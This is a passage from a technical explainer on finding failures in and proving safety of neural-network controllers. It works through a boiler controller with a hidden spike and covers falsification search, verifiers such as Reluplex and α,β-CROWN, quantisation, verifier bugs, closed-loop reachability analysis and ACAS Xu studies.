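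The selection of systems favours any tool that finds failures. Shi and colleagues took eight systems from a collection of 15, leaving out the seven whose controllers had never violated a requirement in earlier experiments. Synthify's success rate could be much lower on a controller with only a few obscure failures. For example, a linear copy of the spiked controller would be almost exactly −0.5x and would never exceed the limit, so Synthify would have no violation to repeat on the real controller.

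### How a search can miss the spike

A search on the spiked controller itself can also fail. The requirement is u ≤ 1, so the robustness of one test is 1 − u, and the search lowers it by raising u. Outside the spike, the slope of u is −0.5, so gradient ascent on u moves left. Of random starts, 65 per cent are to the left of the spike. From there, the search runs to x = −1 and finds a highest command of 0.5. It never evaluates the tip of the spike, where the command is 1.3495.

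A search that starts on the right has to pass the spike. With steps of 0.01, it jumps over the spike nine times out of ten. With steps of 0.0004, it would be sure to land on the near side of the spike and could then climb to the tip. But from x = 1 it would need about 1,750 tests to get there, which is little different from testing a dense grid.

Tests outside the spike also give simulated annealing, evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation no evidence that it exists. These methods work best when robustness falls gradually towards a failure. It may do so around the blocks of failures that Lin and colleagues found, but probably doesn't around the isolated ones.

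### Restarts, coverage and reachability

The simplest remedy is to restart the search from many random points. Suppose each search takes steps of 0.01 and shortens them whenever a step lowers the command. About 35 per cent of searches start to the right of the spike, and one in ten of those lands on the spike and climbs it. About 85 restarts then give a 95 per cent chance of finding the failure. At an average of 100 tests per search, this takes about 8,500 tests, a third as many as random testing. The advantage would mostly disappear with three inputs, because a search path would have to pass through a narrow window in all three at once.

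Some tools choose more carefully where to restart the search. Corso and colleagues describe a method that keeps a rough statistical model of the whole input space and a detailed one of the region being searched. When the search stops improving there, the method uses the rough model to pick a new region.

Coverage-guided search targets states that few tests have reached. A rapidly exploring random tree, a method from robot path planning, picks a random target state, finds the closest state that any simulation has reached, and applies a disturbance that moves the plant towards the target. Repeating this spreads simulated runs through the state space. The tree can also grow backwards from a failure, and Corso and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which this improved the search for rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system. Elimelech and colleagues apply the same kind of planning to a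 car's surroundings. Their search changes the environment a little at a time and re-simulates only the part of the run that each change affects. In their experiments on a car that uses a neural network to avoid obstacles, it outperformed the alternatives they tried.

Measures of test coverage can miss gaps between tests. One such measure is dispersion, the radius of the largest empty space between tests. The 1,001 evenly spaced tests of the spiked controller have a dispersion of 0.001, and the whole spike fits into one of the gaps. Another measure, which is easier to compute, checks only whether there are tests near the points of a reference grid. If the grid has the same spacing as the tests, coverage is 100 per cent even though the tests miss the spike.

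Reachability-guided search discards the parts of the search space that a calculation proves safe. For the spiked controller, a bound on the slope or on the command could rule out everything from −1 to 0.3 at once, leaving only the other 35 per cent to search. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) does something similar for conventional control software. A program that can take three paths at each step has about 3.5 billion possible sequences of paths over 20 steps. RampoNN groups these sequences, calculates limits on the robustness of each group, discards the groups that must be safe and searches the others, starting with the most suspicious. On a water tank and a car engine, it accelerated the search by up to 98.27 per cent. If that figure is the reduction in search time, the search was up to almost 60 times faster.

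In RampoNN, the neural network models the plant, and the controller is ordinary code. Engineers can justify discarding a group only if they know how far the model can differ from the real plant. If the controller were learned, the method would also need bounds on the controller's commands over whole regions of inputs. If those bounds were loose, the calculation could discard very little, and the search would be almost as large as before.

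### What a failed search means

A failed search shows how much effort the tester spent, but it doesn't prove that the controller has no failures. In the experiment with Synthify, PSY-TaLiRo made 500 searches for violations by each of the pendulum, lane-keeping and eight-car platoon controllers and found none. An assessor with only those results might have accepted all three controllers, yet Synthify found violations in every one of its searches.

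The statistical limit of 3/N doesn't apply to a search that finds no failures either, because a search chooses each test according to the results of earlier ones. Ten thousand further steps at x = −1 would add no evidence about x = 0.301. A tester who wants such a limit has to run a separate random campaign or use a weighting method whose assumptions hold.

Comparisons between tools can help an assessor judge how good a search was. In ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition that continued in 2026, teams run their falsification tools on shared models. PSY-TaLiRo won a prize there in 2022, which makes its 500 failed searches more instructive. *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait, 2025) reports that the organisers added five new models that year. New models make it harder for developers to tune a tool to familiar problems, but a good ranking doesn't show how many failures the tool would miss in a different controller.

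The assessor could get more direct evidence by planting known faults in copies of the controller and checking whether the same search, with the same budget, finds them. If the search misses a planted spike, its failure to find a real one is only weak evidence that none exists. Finding all the planted faults would be some evidence that the search can find faults of that kind. Zolfagharian accepts that no testing method can guarantee finding every violation, and therefore supplements STARLA with a monitor that predicts violations while the controller is running.

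## Proving properties of the network over whole input regions

A search can miss a failure that exists, but a proof covers every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody would think of testing. An analyst chooses a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to show that

if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y

where f is the function that the network computes. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, write a large class of requirements in this form. For the boiler controller with the hidden spike, X is the whole range from −1 to 1 and Y contains every command up to 1. A program that proves or refutes such statements is a verifier.

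### Linear pieces instead of points

A verifier cannot check the infinitely many inputs in the input region X one by one, but it can check the linear pieces of a ReLU network, because there are finitely many of them. The network is linear as long as none of its units switches on or off, and k units have at most 2ᵏ combinations of on and off.

The spiked controller's four pieces meet at 0.3005, 0.301 and 0.3015. A linear function on an interval is highest at one of the ends, so the verifier only has to calculate the commands at the pieces' five end points. The highest command is 1.3495, at x = 0.301, so this input is a counterexample to the requirement. If the spike had been low enough for all five commands to meet the requirement, the same calculations would have proved that the controller meets it for every input.

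With several inputs, each piece is a region with flat sides and possibly a great many corners. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds the highest output on such a piece without visiting every corner. The number of combinations is a harder problem. Most of them never occur, but identifying which ones can be skipped takes computation. Practical methods differ mainly in how they avoid listing them all.

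### Satisfiability solving

*Reluplex* (2017) looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output is outside Y. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds. For the spiked controller, the unknowns are x, the input z and output y of each of the three spike units, and the command. Every relation between them is linear except the three of the form y = max(0, z).

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for solving linear constraints. It lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and corrects the inconsistency later. Suppose the linear constraints alone give x = 0, with an output of 0.0005 from the first unit and 0 from the other two. The command is then 3,000 × 0.0005 = 1.5, which is above the limit and so meets the condition the solver is searching for. But the first unit's input is −0.3005, so its output should be 0.

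The solver can repair this by lowering the output to 0, which makes the command safe again, or by raising the unit's input to 0.0005, which moves x to 0.301. After the second repair, all three units are consistent and the command is 1.3495, so the solver has found a real counterexample.

In a larger network, repairing one unit can break another, and the repairs could go on forever. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, one where a troublesome unit is on and one where it is off. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), some splits may be necessary to guarantee that the solver stops, but many problems need none.

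### Mixed-integer programming

A verifier can also ask for the highest command in X and compare it with the limit. Mixed-integer programming does this by giving each unit a switch s, which must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). If the unit's input z is known to lie between a negative number a and a positive number b, four linear conditions describe the unit exactly:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ b · s,  y ≤ z − a · (1 − s)

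When s = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y = z. When s = 0, the first and third force y = 0. Any general-purpose solver that handles whole-number variables can then search for the highest command.

Such a solver usually starts by letting every switch take fractional values, which leaves an easy linear program. For the spiked controller, this relaxed problem has a maximum of about 2,728, which is far too high to be a useful bound. However, the maximum occurs at x = 0.301, and running the real network on that input gives the counterexample. To prove that no command is higher than 1.3495, the solver then sets the switches to 0 or 1 one at a time and discards each case whose relaxed maximum is no higher than that.

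### Bounding the output

The numbers a and b have to come from somewhere, and the simplest source is interval arithmetic. If x is between −1 and 1, the outputs of the three spike units are between 0 and 0.6995, 0.699 and 0.6985 respectively. The command can't exceed the sum of the most unfavourable values:

0.5 + 3000 · (0.6995 − 2 · 0 + 0.6985) = 4194.5

The bound is correct but useless because it combines values that cannot all occur at the same x. Its value for −0.5x occurs only at x = −1, its outputs for the first and third units occur only at x = 1, and its output for the second unit requires x to be at most 0.301.

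Linear bound propagation gives tighter limits because it remembers how each unit depends on x. If a unit's input z stays on one side of zero, its output is exactly 0 or exactly z. If z can range from a negative a to a positive b, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

α · z ≤ r(z) ≤ b · (z − a) / (b − a)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line may have any slope α between 0 and 1. For the command's upper limit, the verifier uses the upper line for units with positive weights and the lower line for units with negative weights. This gives

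u(x) ≤ −0.5x + 3000 · [0.699(x + 1) − 2α(x − 0.301)]

The right-hand side is linear in x, so it reaches its maximum at x = −1 or x = 1. This maximum is 4,193.5 with α = 0, which is hardly better than before. With the best choice, α ≈ 0.35, it falls to about 2,728, the same as in the relaxed mixed-integer problem.

In a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each layer of ReLUs with its bounding lines until only the inputs remain. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, compare the running time with that of a backward pass in training. Their tutorial explains how control engineers can use α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition, in 2025 and 2026. The α refers to the slopes of the lower bounding lines, which the program tunes to get the tightest bound.

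### Branch-and-bound

A bound of 2,728 cannot show that a requirement of 1 is met, but the lines fit more closely over a smaller range. Branch-and-bound therefore splits the range wherever the bound is inconclusive and bounds each part separately.

For the spiked controller, the first split is at 0. All spike units are off on the left half, so the bound there is exactly 0.5 and that half needs no further splitting. The bound on the right half is still 1,262. Splitting the right half at 0.5 proves the interval from 0.5 to 1 safe, because all three units are on there and their contributions cancel. The bound on the remaining quarter of the range is 719. Each further split settles half of the remaining interval and leaves the other half unresolved.

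After 12 splits, the only undecided interval runs from about 0.30078 to 0.30127. Its bound is 1.3495, and a test at its midpoint gives a command of 1.27, which violates the requirement. The verifier has bounded 25 intervals and tested a point in each, while a grid needs about 8,600 tests to guarantee that one falls in the violating interval. If the limit were 1.5, the same 12 splits would be enough to prove that the controller never exceeds it.

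α,β-CROWN works on the same principle with many refinements. It starts with a gradient search for a counterexample, since finding one makes a proof unnecessary. If that fails, it computes bounds over the whole region once, and splits only if they are inconclusive. With several inputs, a common rule is to split the one for which the slope of the bound times the width of the range is largest. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of parts at the same time, and the program keeps looking for counterexamples inside them. If time runs out first, it reports that it has no answer.

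The program can also split on units instead of inputs, assuming in one branch that a unit is on and in the other that it is off. The β in its name refers to the method that includes these assumptions when computing the bounds. Splitting on inputs works well for a controller with a few sensors, but a camera image has thousands of inputs, and halving the range of one pixel changes the bounds very little.

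### Soundness, completeness and the worst case

A sound verifier never classifies an unsafe network as safe, and a complete one always returns a result of safe or unsafe. The table assumes exact arithmetic and a verifier without bugs.

| Method | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Yes, because it never calls a network safe | No |
| One pass of interval or linear bounds | Yes | No |
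| Reluplex | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| Mixed-integer programming | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| Branch-and-bound on units | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| Branch-and-bound on inputs | Yes | Yes, unless the worst output lies exactly on the limit |

The last exception arises because the bound on a shrinking region may approach the limit without reaching it. Branch-and-bound restores completeness to methods based on approximate bounds. Fink and colleagues write that it restores soundness, but these methods are already sound.

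Completeness guarantees only that a verifier will eventually reach a verdict. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, is complete for ReLU networks "given enough time", according to its developers in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. That time can grow exponentially, because ReLU networks can encode logic problems that have no known fast general solution.

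*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of test problems built from logical formulas, each made up of clauses such as "A or not B". This clause is false only when A is 0 and B is 1, and a single ReLU, r(B − A), outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the three others. With one unit per clause and two more per variable to force the inputs to be 0 or 1, a small network can reach a certain output exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be made true, and most computer scientists doubt that any algorithm can do this.

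However, the worst case is not typical. The competition's formulas had up to 100 variables, which allows about 10³⁰ assignments, and four verifiers solved all 100 problems with a time limit of under two minutes per problem. The difficulty depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. Another set of problems contains networks rewritten so that more of their units can switch within X, which makes them harder to verify even though they compute the same function.

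### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The ACAS Xu networks were the case study for Reluplex, which handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. Each network scores five possible advisories. One property requires that, when two aircraft have a large vertical separation and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network either repeat that advisory or indicate that there is no conflict. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither.

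Four of the ten original properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, which makes 186 checks. In the original experiments, these checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a new verifier called Vibecheck each solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47. α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of the proofs.

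Better hardware explains part of the progress, but the algorithms matter too. SuperSimple, an entry that deliberately used only a gradient search and simple bounds without splitting, solved 92 of the 186.

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent). The table shows its results on some of these problems, starting with those closest to control.

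| Problem set | Subject | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100 |
| cersyve | Safety conditions for nine control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100 |
| ml4acopf | Power flow in an electricity grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 98.6 |
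| CIFAR-100 | Image recognition | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80 |
| TinyImageNet | Image recognition | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5 |
| ViT | Image recognition with transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5 |
| VGGNet16 | Image recognition | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but under two thirds of the problems for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the VGGNet16 problems let only a single pixel vary, so the input region X is tiny. The transformers contain operations more complicated than ReLUs, and their problem set excludes problems that a simple method could solve.

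Because of this kind of selection, the percentages also don't show how often a verifier succeeds in practice. For one set of problems, the proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and it timed out on only 5 per cent. He then chose 60 problems, deliberately including a large share of hard ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 63 per cent of them in the competition. The six networks had also been trained to be easier to verify, so the timeout rate would probably be higher for an ordinary network.

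α,β-CROWN solved every problem about the networks for the quadrotor, the collision avoidance system and the taxiing aircraft. These networks have few inputs and are far below the four million parameters that Schöning and Pfisterer call lightweight. Network size alone is therefore no longer a good reason to rely only on tests for a controller that reads only a few sensors.

### A cooling tower at CERN

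CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has a learned controller of this kind for its cooling towers. The network imitates a model predictive controller, which needs much more computation. Fink and colleagues report that Lopez and others verified selected control properties of the network, and explain one property in detail.

The engineers wanted to know whether the network could ever run the fan at speeds within a certain range, say between 40 and 60 per cent. A verifier proves statements about all inputs, so they had to state the opposite, that the fan speed is outside the range for every possible input. If the verifier proves this, the network can never run the fan at those speeds. If it finds a counterexample, that input makes the fan run at a speed within the range.

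Here X is the network's whole input domain, not a small neighbourhood of one reading. However, the property only describes which speeds the fan can reach, so the controller could still set the wrong speed on a hot day. For safety, the engineers would also need properties such as "whenever the water is above a certain temperature, the fan runs at 80 per cent or more".

Fink and colleagues describe translating requirements as a major difficulty in its own right. A safety engineer states what must not happen, a control engineer turns this into limits on measurable quantities, and a specialist in formal methods writes it in a form that the verifier accepts. They often have to repeat this several times because each field uses different terms. An error at any step can lead to a valid proof of the wrong property.

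### Rounding and quantisation

Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a controller computes with a limited number of digits. If engineers store the spiked controller's constants as ordinary 32-bit numbers, rounding can change its command by up to about 0.0002 within the spike. If a proof shows that the command stays below 1 by a smaller margin than that, it wouldn't cover the program that runs on the boiler.

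Quantisation, which stores weights as small whole numbers to save memory and computing time, can do much more damage. The spike units have output weights of 3,000, −6,000 and 3,000. Suppose engineers store them as whole numbers from −127 to 127, multiplied by a common scale of 6,000/127. Each weight of 3,000 corresponds to 63.5 steps and rounds to 64, or about 3,024, so the three weights no longer cancel to the right of the spike. At x = 1, when the water is hottest, the command exceeds 30. A proof that the original network never exceeds 1.5 would still be correct, but it would not apply to the quantised network.

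A single test at x = 1 would expose the fault, which is a good reason to keep testing the actual program even after a proof. Engineers can also verify the quantised network, with its rounded weights, instead of the original. To account for the remaining rounding errors, the verifier can round every upper bound up and every lower bound down, which keeps the result valid. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of floating-point soundness on CPUs but not on GPUs. A simpler remedy is to prove a stricter limit, such as 0.99 instead of 1, and show separately that rounding errors can't exceed the difference.

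Rounding also affects counterexamples. In earlier competitions, a verifier could earn points with an input that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within X, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed program. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets points, but the result can't overturn another verifier's proof.

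This leaves some contradictions in place. In a set of 50 adaptive cruise control problems, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples. At least one problem must therefore have both a credited proof and a credited counterexample, probably because its worst output is almost exactly on the limit. A safety assessor should treat such a case as a failure, since the network has no margin left.

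### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and a bug in one can lead it to certify an unsafe network as safe. The 2026 competition recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN, and none for PyRAT or Vibecheck. Another newcomer, Agate, had 955, which its developer traced to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The count therefore includes many harmless cases, in which a verifier reported a network as unsafe without a valid counterexample, as well as the dangerous ones, in which it reported an unsafe network as safe.

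The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they detect a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample. On the transformer problems, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proving all 200 properties, while no other entry proved more than 123. ACT may simply be better at these networks, although it gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. But the proposers had removed most of the properties with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set can therefore hardly reveal a false proof.

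Test problems with known answers, such as the logic formulas described above and SoundnessBench, provide a better check. SoundnessBench plants counterexamples that a gradient search is unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, proved 14 properties and received a penalty for the one remaining problem. PyRAT found only seven, but it left the others undecided instead of reporting them as safe. Undecided results are acceptable in a safety assessment, unlike even a single false proof.

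A more thorough answer is to make the verifier produce a proof that a separate program can check. If the spiked controller's limit were 1.5, the proof could consist of 13 intervals and a slope α for each unit that can switch within them. The checker would confirm that the intervals cover the whole range and recalculate the 13 bounds, preferably with exact fractions. It wouldn't need the graphics processor, the gradient search or the rules for choosing where to split, so it would be short and much easier to review than the verifier.

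Researchers have published several methods for producing such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal. Vibecheck, which finished second, is an example of why this would be useful. Its team had an AI coding assistant write it within two months. Few assessors would want to certify a boiler based on such code, but with a checked proof they wouldn't have to trust the code.

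### Properties that cover a whole domain

Fink and colleagues note that most algorithms and tools restrict X to small changes around one fixed input. For an image network, a typical property is that slight changes to the pixels of one photograph never change the answer. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs but only a very small part of the domain. For a controller with five inputs, a box that extends 1 per cent of the range in each direction covers 0.02⁵ of the domain, so covering the whole domain would take more than 300 million such boxes. A few hundred local proofs are therefore closer to a few hundred tests than to a proof about the whole controller.

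This restriction is mostly due to computing effort, and it is often unnecessary for controllers with few inputs. The properties in the cersyve set apply to every state within stated bounds, in up to six dimensions. It is therefore realistic to verify a network controller over its whole operational design domain if that domain consists of a range for each of a few readings.

The domain is difficult to define for camera images, since most combinations of pixels don't look like a real scene. For the taxiing aircraft, researchers attached a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all 60 verification problems about it. However, the proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, so they don't cover wet runways if the generator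 never produces one.

Someone also has to know what the output should be throughout a large region. Requirements that compare two inputs can help. For the boiler, an engineer might require that hotter water never leads to a higher burner command, without setting a numerical limit on the command. To check this, a verifier analyses two copies of the network together, one with each input. The spiked controller fails because its command rises from −0.15 at x = 0.3005 to 1.35 at x = 0.301. The property format that the competition introduced in 2026 can express such comparisons.

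Such a comparison still concerns single decisions. The requirement "The temperature must never go above 60 °C" concerns the boiler's behavior over time, and each command changes the readings on which the next one depends. Fink and colleagues point out that verifiers for the network alone generally can't prove such a requirement, because the proof must also include the plant.

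## Computing every state the closed loop can reach

Adding the plant to the boiler example takes one equation. Suppose that the deviation x changes at each step to

x⁺ = 1.2x + u

where x⁺ is the next deviation and u is the controller's command, and that the boiler is safe as long as |x| ≤ 1. Without control, any deviation grows by 20 per cent per step. A real boiler is more forgiving, because hot water cools by itself. Away from the spike the controller commands −0.5x, so the next deviation is 0.7x and the water returns towards its target.

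A run that starts at 0.43 moves to 0.301, the tip of the spike. The controller then commands 1.3495, and the next deviation is 1.2 × 0.301 + 1.3495 = 1.71, far outside the safe range. Runs that start close to 0.301, 0.43, 0.614 or 0.878 fail in the same way after one to four steps. They make up about 0.17 per cent of all starts.

The earlier requirement, u ≤ 1, doesn't prevent this. At x = 0.3008 the command is only 0.75, but the next deviation is 1.11. The command meets the requirement for about half of the inputs that send the water out of the safe range in one step. At x = 0.9, even a command of 0 is dangerous, because the deviation grows to 1.08. The requirement would also rule out a command of 1.2 at x = −0.9, when the water is much too cold, even though that command would bring the deviation to a safe 0.12.

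In this example, the loop makes the failure easier to find. About 1,700 simulated runs from random starts give a 95 per cent chance that at least one leaves the safe range, while testing single commands at random takes 25,700 tests for the same chance of finding the failure. Simulating a run from each of the 1,001 grid inputs that missed the spike would also reveal it, because the runs from 0.430, 0.614 and 0.878 fail. The tester would have to check every step, though, because the deviation falls from 1.71 to 1.20 and then to 0.84. A loop can also make a failure harder to find. No run that starts in the safe range moves to 0.9, so a spike there would affect only the runs that start on it.

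### Enclosing the states step by step

Reachability analysis follows all possible runs at once. It works with sets of states instead of single states:

1. Enclose all the starting states in a set that a program can describe easily, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's commands over this set, with the same methods that verifiers use for a network on its own.
3. Push the set and the commands through the plant model to get a set that contains every possible next state.
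4. Test whether this set overlaps with the unsafe states.
5. Repeat from the new set.

Suppose the runs start between 0.42 and 0.44. After one step they are between 0.294 and 0.308. In that range the command can be as high as 1.3495, so the next set extends to 1.71 and overlaps the unsafe states. The program can then simulate runs from the original range to look for one that really fails.

If none of the computed sets overlaps the unsafe states, every run is safe for the number of steps covered. A real plant keeps moving between commands, so a complete proof must also enclose the states it passes through in between.

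The computed sets are usually over-approximations: they contain every reachable state and possibly some that no run can reach. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, note that the exact problem is undecidable for nonlinear plants, so no program can answer it correctly in every case. If an over-approximation overlaps with the unsafe states, the controller is not verified, but it may still be safe because the set may be too large. An assessor needs an actual run that fails to call the controller unsafe.

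### How the error grows

Computed sets can quickly become too large, even for a harmless controller. Without its spike, the boiler controller is u = −0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, the term 1.2x is between −1.2 and 1.2 and the command u is between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds these terms separately and adds the bounds, which puts the next deviation between −1.7 and 1.7. The deviation cannot reach 1.7, because that would require a command of 0.5 at x = 1, where the controller commands −0.5. An analysis that keeps the relation between x and u calculates 1.2x − 0.5x = 0.7x and gets the correct range, −0.7 to 0.7.

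| Steps | x and u treated as independent | Relation between x and u kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±1.7 | ±0.7 |
| 2 | ±2.89 | ±0.49 |
| 3 | ±4.91 | ±0.34 |
| 10 | ±202 | ±0.03 |

The first method can't prove that this loop is safe for even one step, although every run in it moves steadily towards the target.

With two or more state variables, the shape of the set causes another error, which engineers call the wrapping effect. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, as an oscillating system might. An upright square of starting states becomes tilted, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the original square. If the program replaces the set with such a box at every step, the box is 16 times as wide after eight steps, although the true set has returned to where it started.

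### Zonotopes, Taylor models and splitting

A zonotope is a set whose sides need not be parallel to the axes. It contains every point made by adding several fixed directions to a centre, each direction multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. The program tracks which quantities depend on the same number. In the boiler example, x = a and u = −0.5a with the same a, so the next deviation is 0.7a.

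A network with bends needs an extra term. If a straight line describes the command to within 0.1, the program writes u = −0.5a + 0.1b, where b is a new number between −1 and 1. The next deviation is 0.7a + 0.1b, which is at most 0.8. After another step with the same error bound, it is 0.49a + 0.07b + 0.1c, where c is also between −1 and 1, so it is at most 0.66. Every step adds a term, so tools merge small terms from time to time, which makes the set slightly larger.

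Taylor models can also represent curves. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe a Taylor model as a polynomial plus an interval that bounds everything the polynomial leaves out. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, for example,

sin x = x − x³/6 + an error between −0.0003 and 0.0003

If a plant's equation contains x − sin x and x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, interval arithmetic gives a range of about ±0.98 for that expression. A Taylor model expands sin x into a polynomial that starts with x, so the two x terms cancel and the range shrinks to ±0.0211, close to the true ±0.0206.

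Most plant models are differential equations, and the program has to prove that its polynomial stays close to the unknown solution. It picks a trial error interval and integrates once with that interval included. If the resulting error lies inside the trial interval, the interval is valid and the program can try to tighten it. Otherwise, the program enlarges the interval and tries again.

The simplest way to reduce the error is to split the starting set. Suppose the program still uses plain interval arithmetic on the spike-free boiler, but divides the starting set into four equal parts. For the part from 0.5 to 1, the term 1.2x is between 0.6 and 1.2 and the command is between −0.5 and −0.25, so the next deviation is between 0.1 and 0.95. The other three parts also stay within ±0.95, which proves that one step is safe. Splitting works for any plant and network, but halving the range of every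 variable turns one box into 8 boxes when there are three variables and 64 when there are six.

### From a few steps to unlimited time

The ±0.95 bound in the last example proves that the loop is safe for unlimited time. Every run that starts within ±1 is still within ±1 after one step, so the same bound applies after every later step. The range ±1 is a fixed point of the analysis, because further steps add no new states to it.

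Without a fixed point, the proof covers only the computed steps. A controller proven safe for 20 seconds could fail at 21 seconds. This may not matter if the task ends by then, for example because two aircraft have passed each other, but it matters for a boiler controller, which runs for years.

### ACAS Xu in the loop

None of the standard properties that verifiers check for the ACAS Xu networks guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because that depends on how the aircraft respond to a series of advisories. Clavière and colleagues analysed the closed loop for two aircraft at the same altitude, with the intruder flying straight ahead at 600 feet per second and the equipped aircraft flying at 700. Each encounter started with the intruder 8,000 feet away, and they counted any distance below 500 feet as a collision.

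The possible starting positions form a circle around the equipped aircraft. A single box around this circle would include its centre, where the aircraft have already collided, so Clavière and colleagues had to split the starting set before the analysis. They divided the positions into 629 arcs and the headings into 316 ranges, which gave 198,764 boxes. For each box, they enclosed the motion of the aircraft over each second, computed which of the five advisories the network might give next, and followed each possible one. They merged nearby sets when necessary to keep no more than five at a time. When they couldn't prove a box safe, they split it into eight smaller ones, for at most two rounds of splitting.

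After 12 days of computing, Clavière and colleagues had proved the system safe for 90.3 per cent of the starting states. Coverage was lowest, at around 75 per cent, when the intruder approached from the front left or front right. For the remaining 9.7 per cent of states, the proof may have failed because collisions can occur or only because the computed sets grew too large. They suggest that a monitor could switch to a more robust controller in these situations. The proof covers only one pair of speeds, while the networks' training data cover speeds of up to 1,200 feet per second.

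Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, allowed the full range of speeds and worked backwards from the collisions. They modified the system to round the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each network runs. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so the program can run the network on each relevant one instead of bounding its outputs.

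The analysis divides the collision states into small sets. For each set, it computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the last advisory was, for example, "strong left". It then runs the networks on the rounded states in that region and keeps only those for which a network gives "strong left". It repeats this second by second. If every branch runs out of states, no encounter can lead to a collision. If a branch reaches back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where encounters begin, the rounded system is unsafe.

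A collision in the rounded system might be caused by the rounding, so Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks also led to a collision in the model. These collisions occurred even though the model assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that never turns, and even though the networks have many of the properties their designers wanted. The result applies to networks that compress an early prototype, not to every version of ACAS Xu.

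Under stricter limits on the equipped aircraft's speed, they proved that the rounded system was safe. For that proof to apply to the aircraft, engineers would have to install the rounding there too. The analysis also checks for collisions only once per second, so two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. This doesn't invalidate the collisions Bak and Tran found, but a complete safety proof would have to cover the time between checks, as Clavière and colleagues' proof does.

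### What current tools handle

ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition that also compares falsification tools, has had a category for neural-network controllers in closed loop since 2019. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round, in which four tools worked on the 12 benchmarks used in 2025. The competition is friendly and doesn't rank the tools.

| Tool | How it encloses the reachable states |
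|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved edges |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds for the network, Taylor models for the plant, and splitting |
| immrax | Intervals or polytopes combined with linear bounds for the network |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant |

CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops. CORA usually begins with random simulations and tries to prove safety only if none fails. When a simulated run fails, CORA repeats it with sets, because rounding errors could make an ordinary simulation wrong.

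The tools don't always prove exactly the same thing. A real controller reads its sensors at fixed intervals and holds its command in between, but immrax models the command as changing continuously. An assessor using its result would have to show that this difference doesn't matter.

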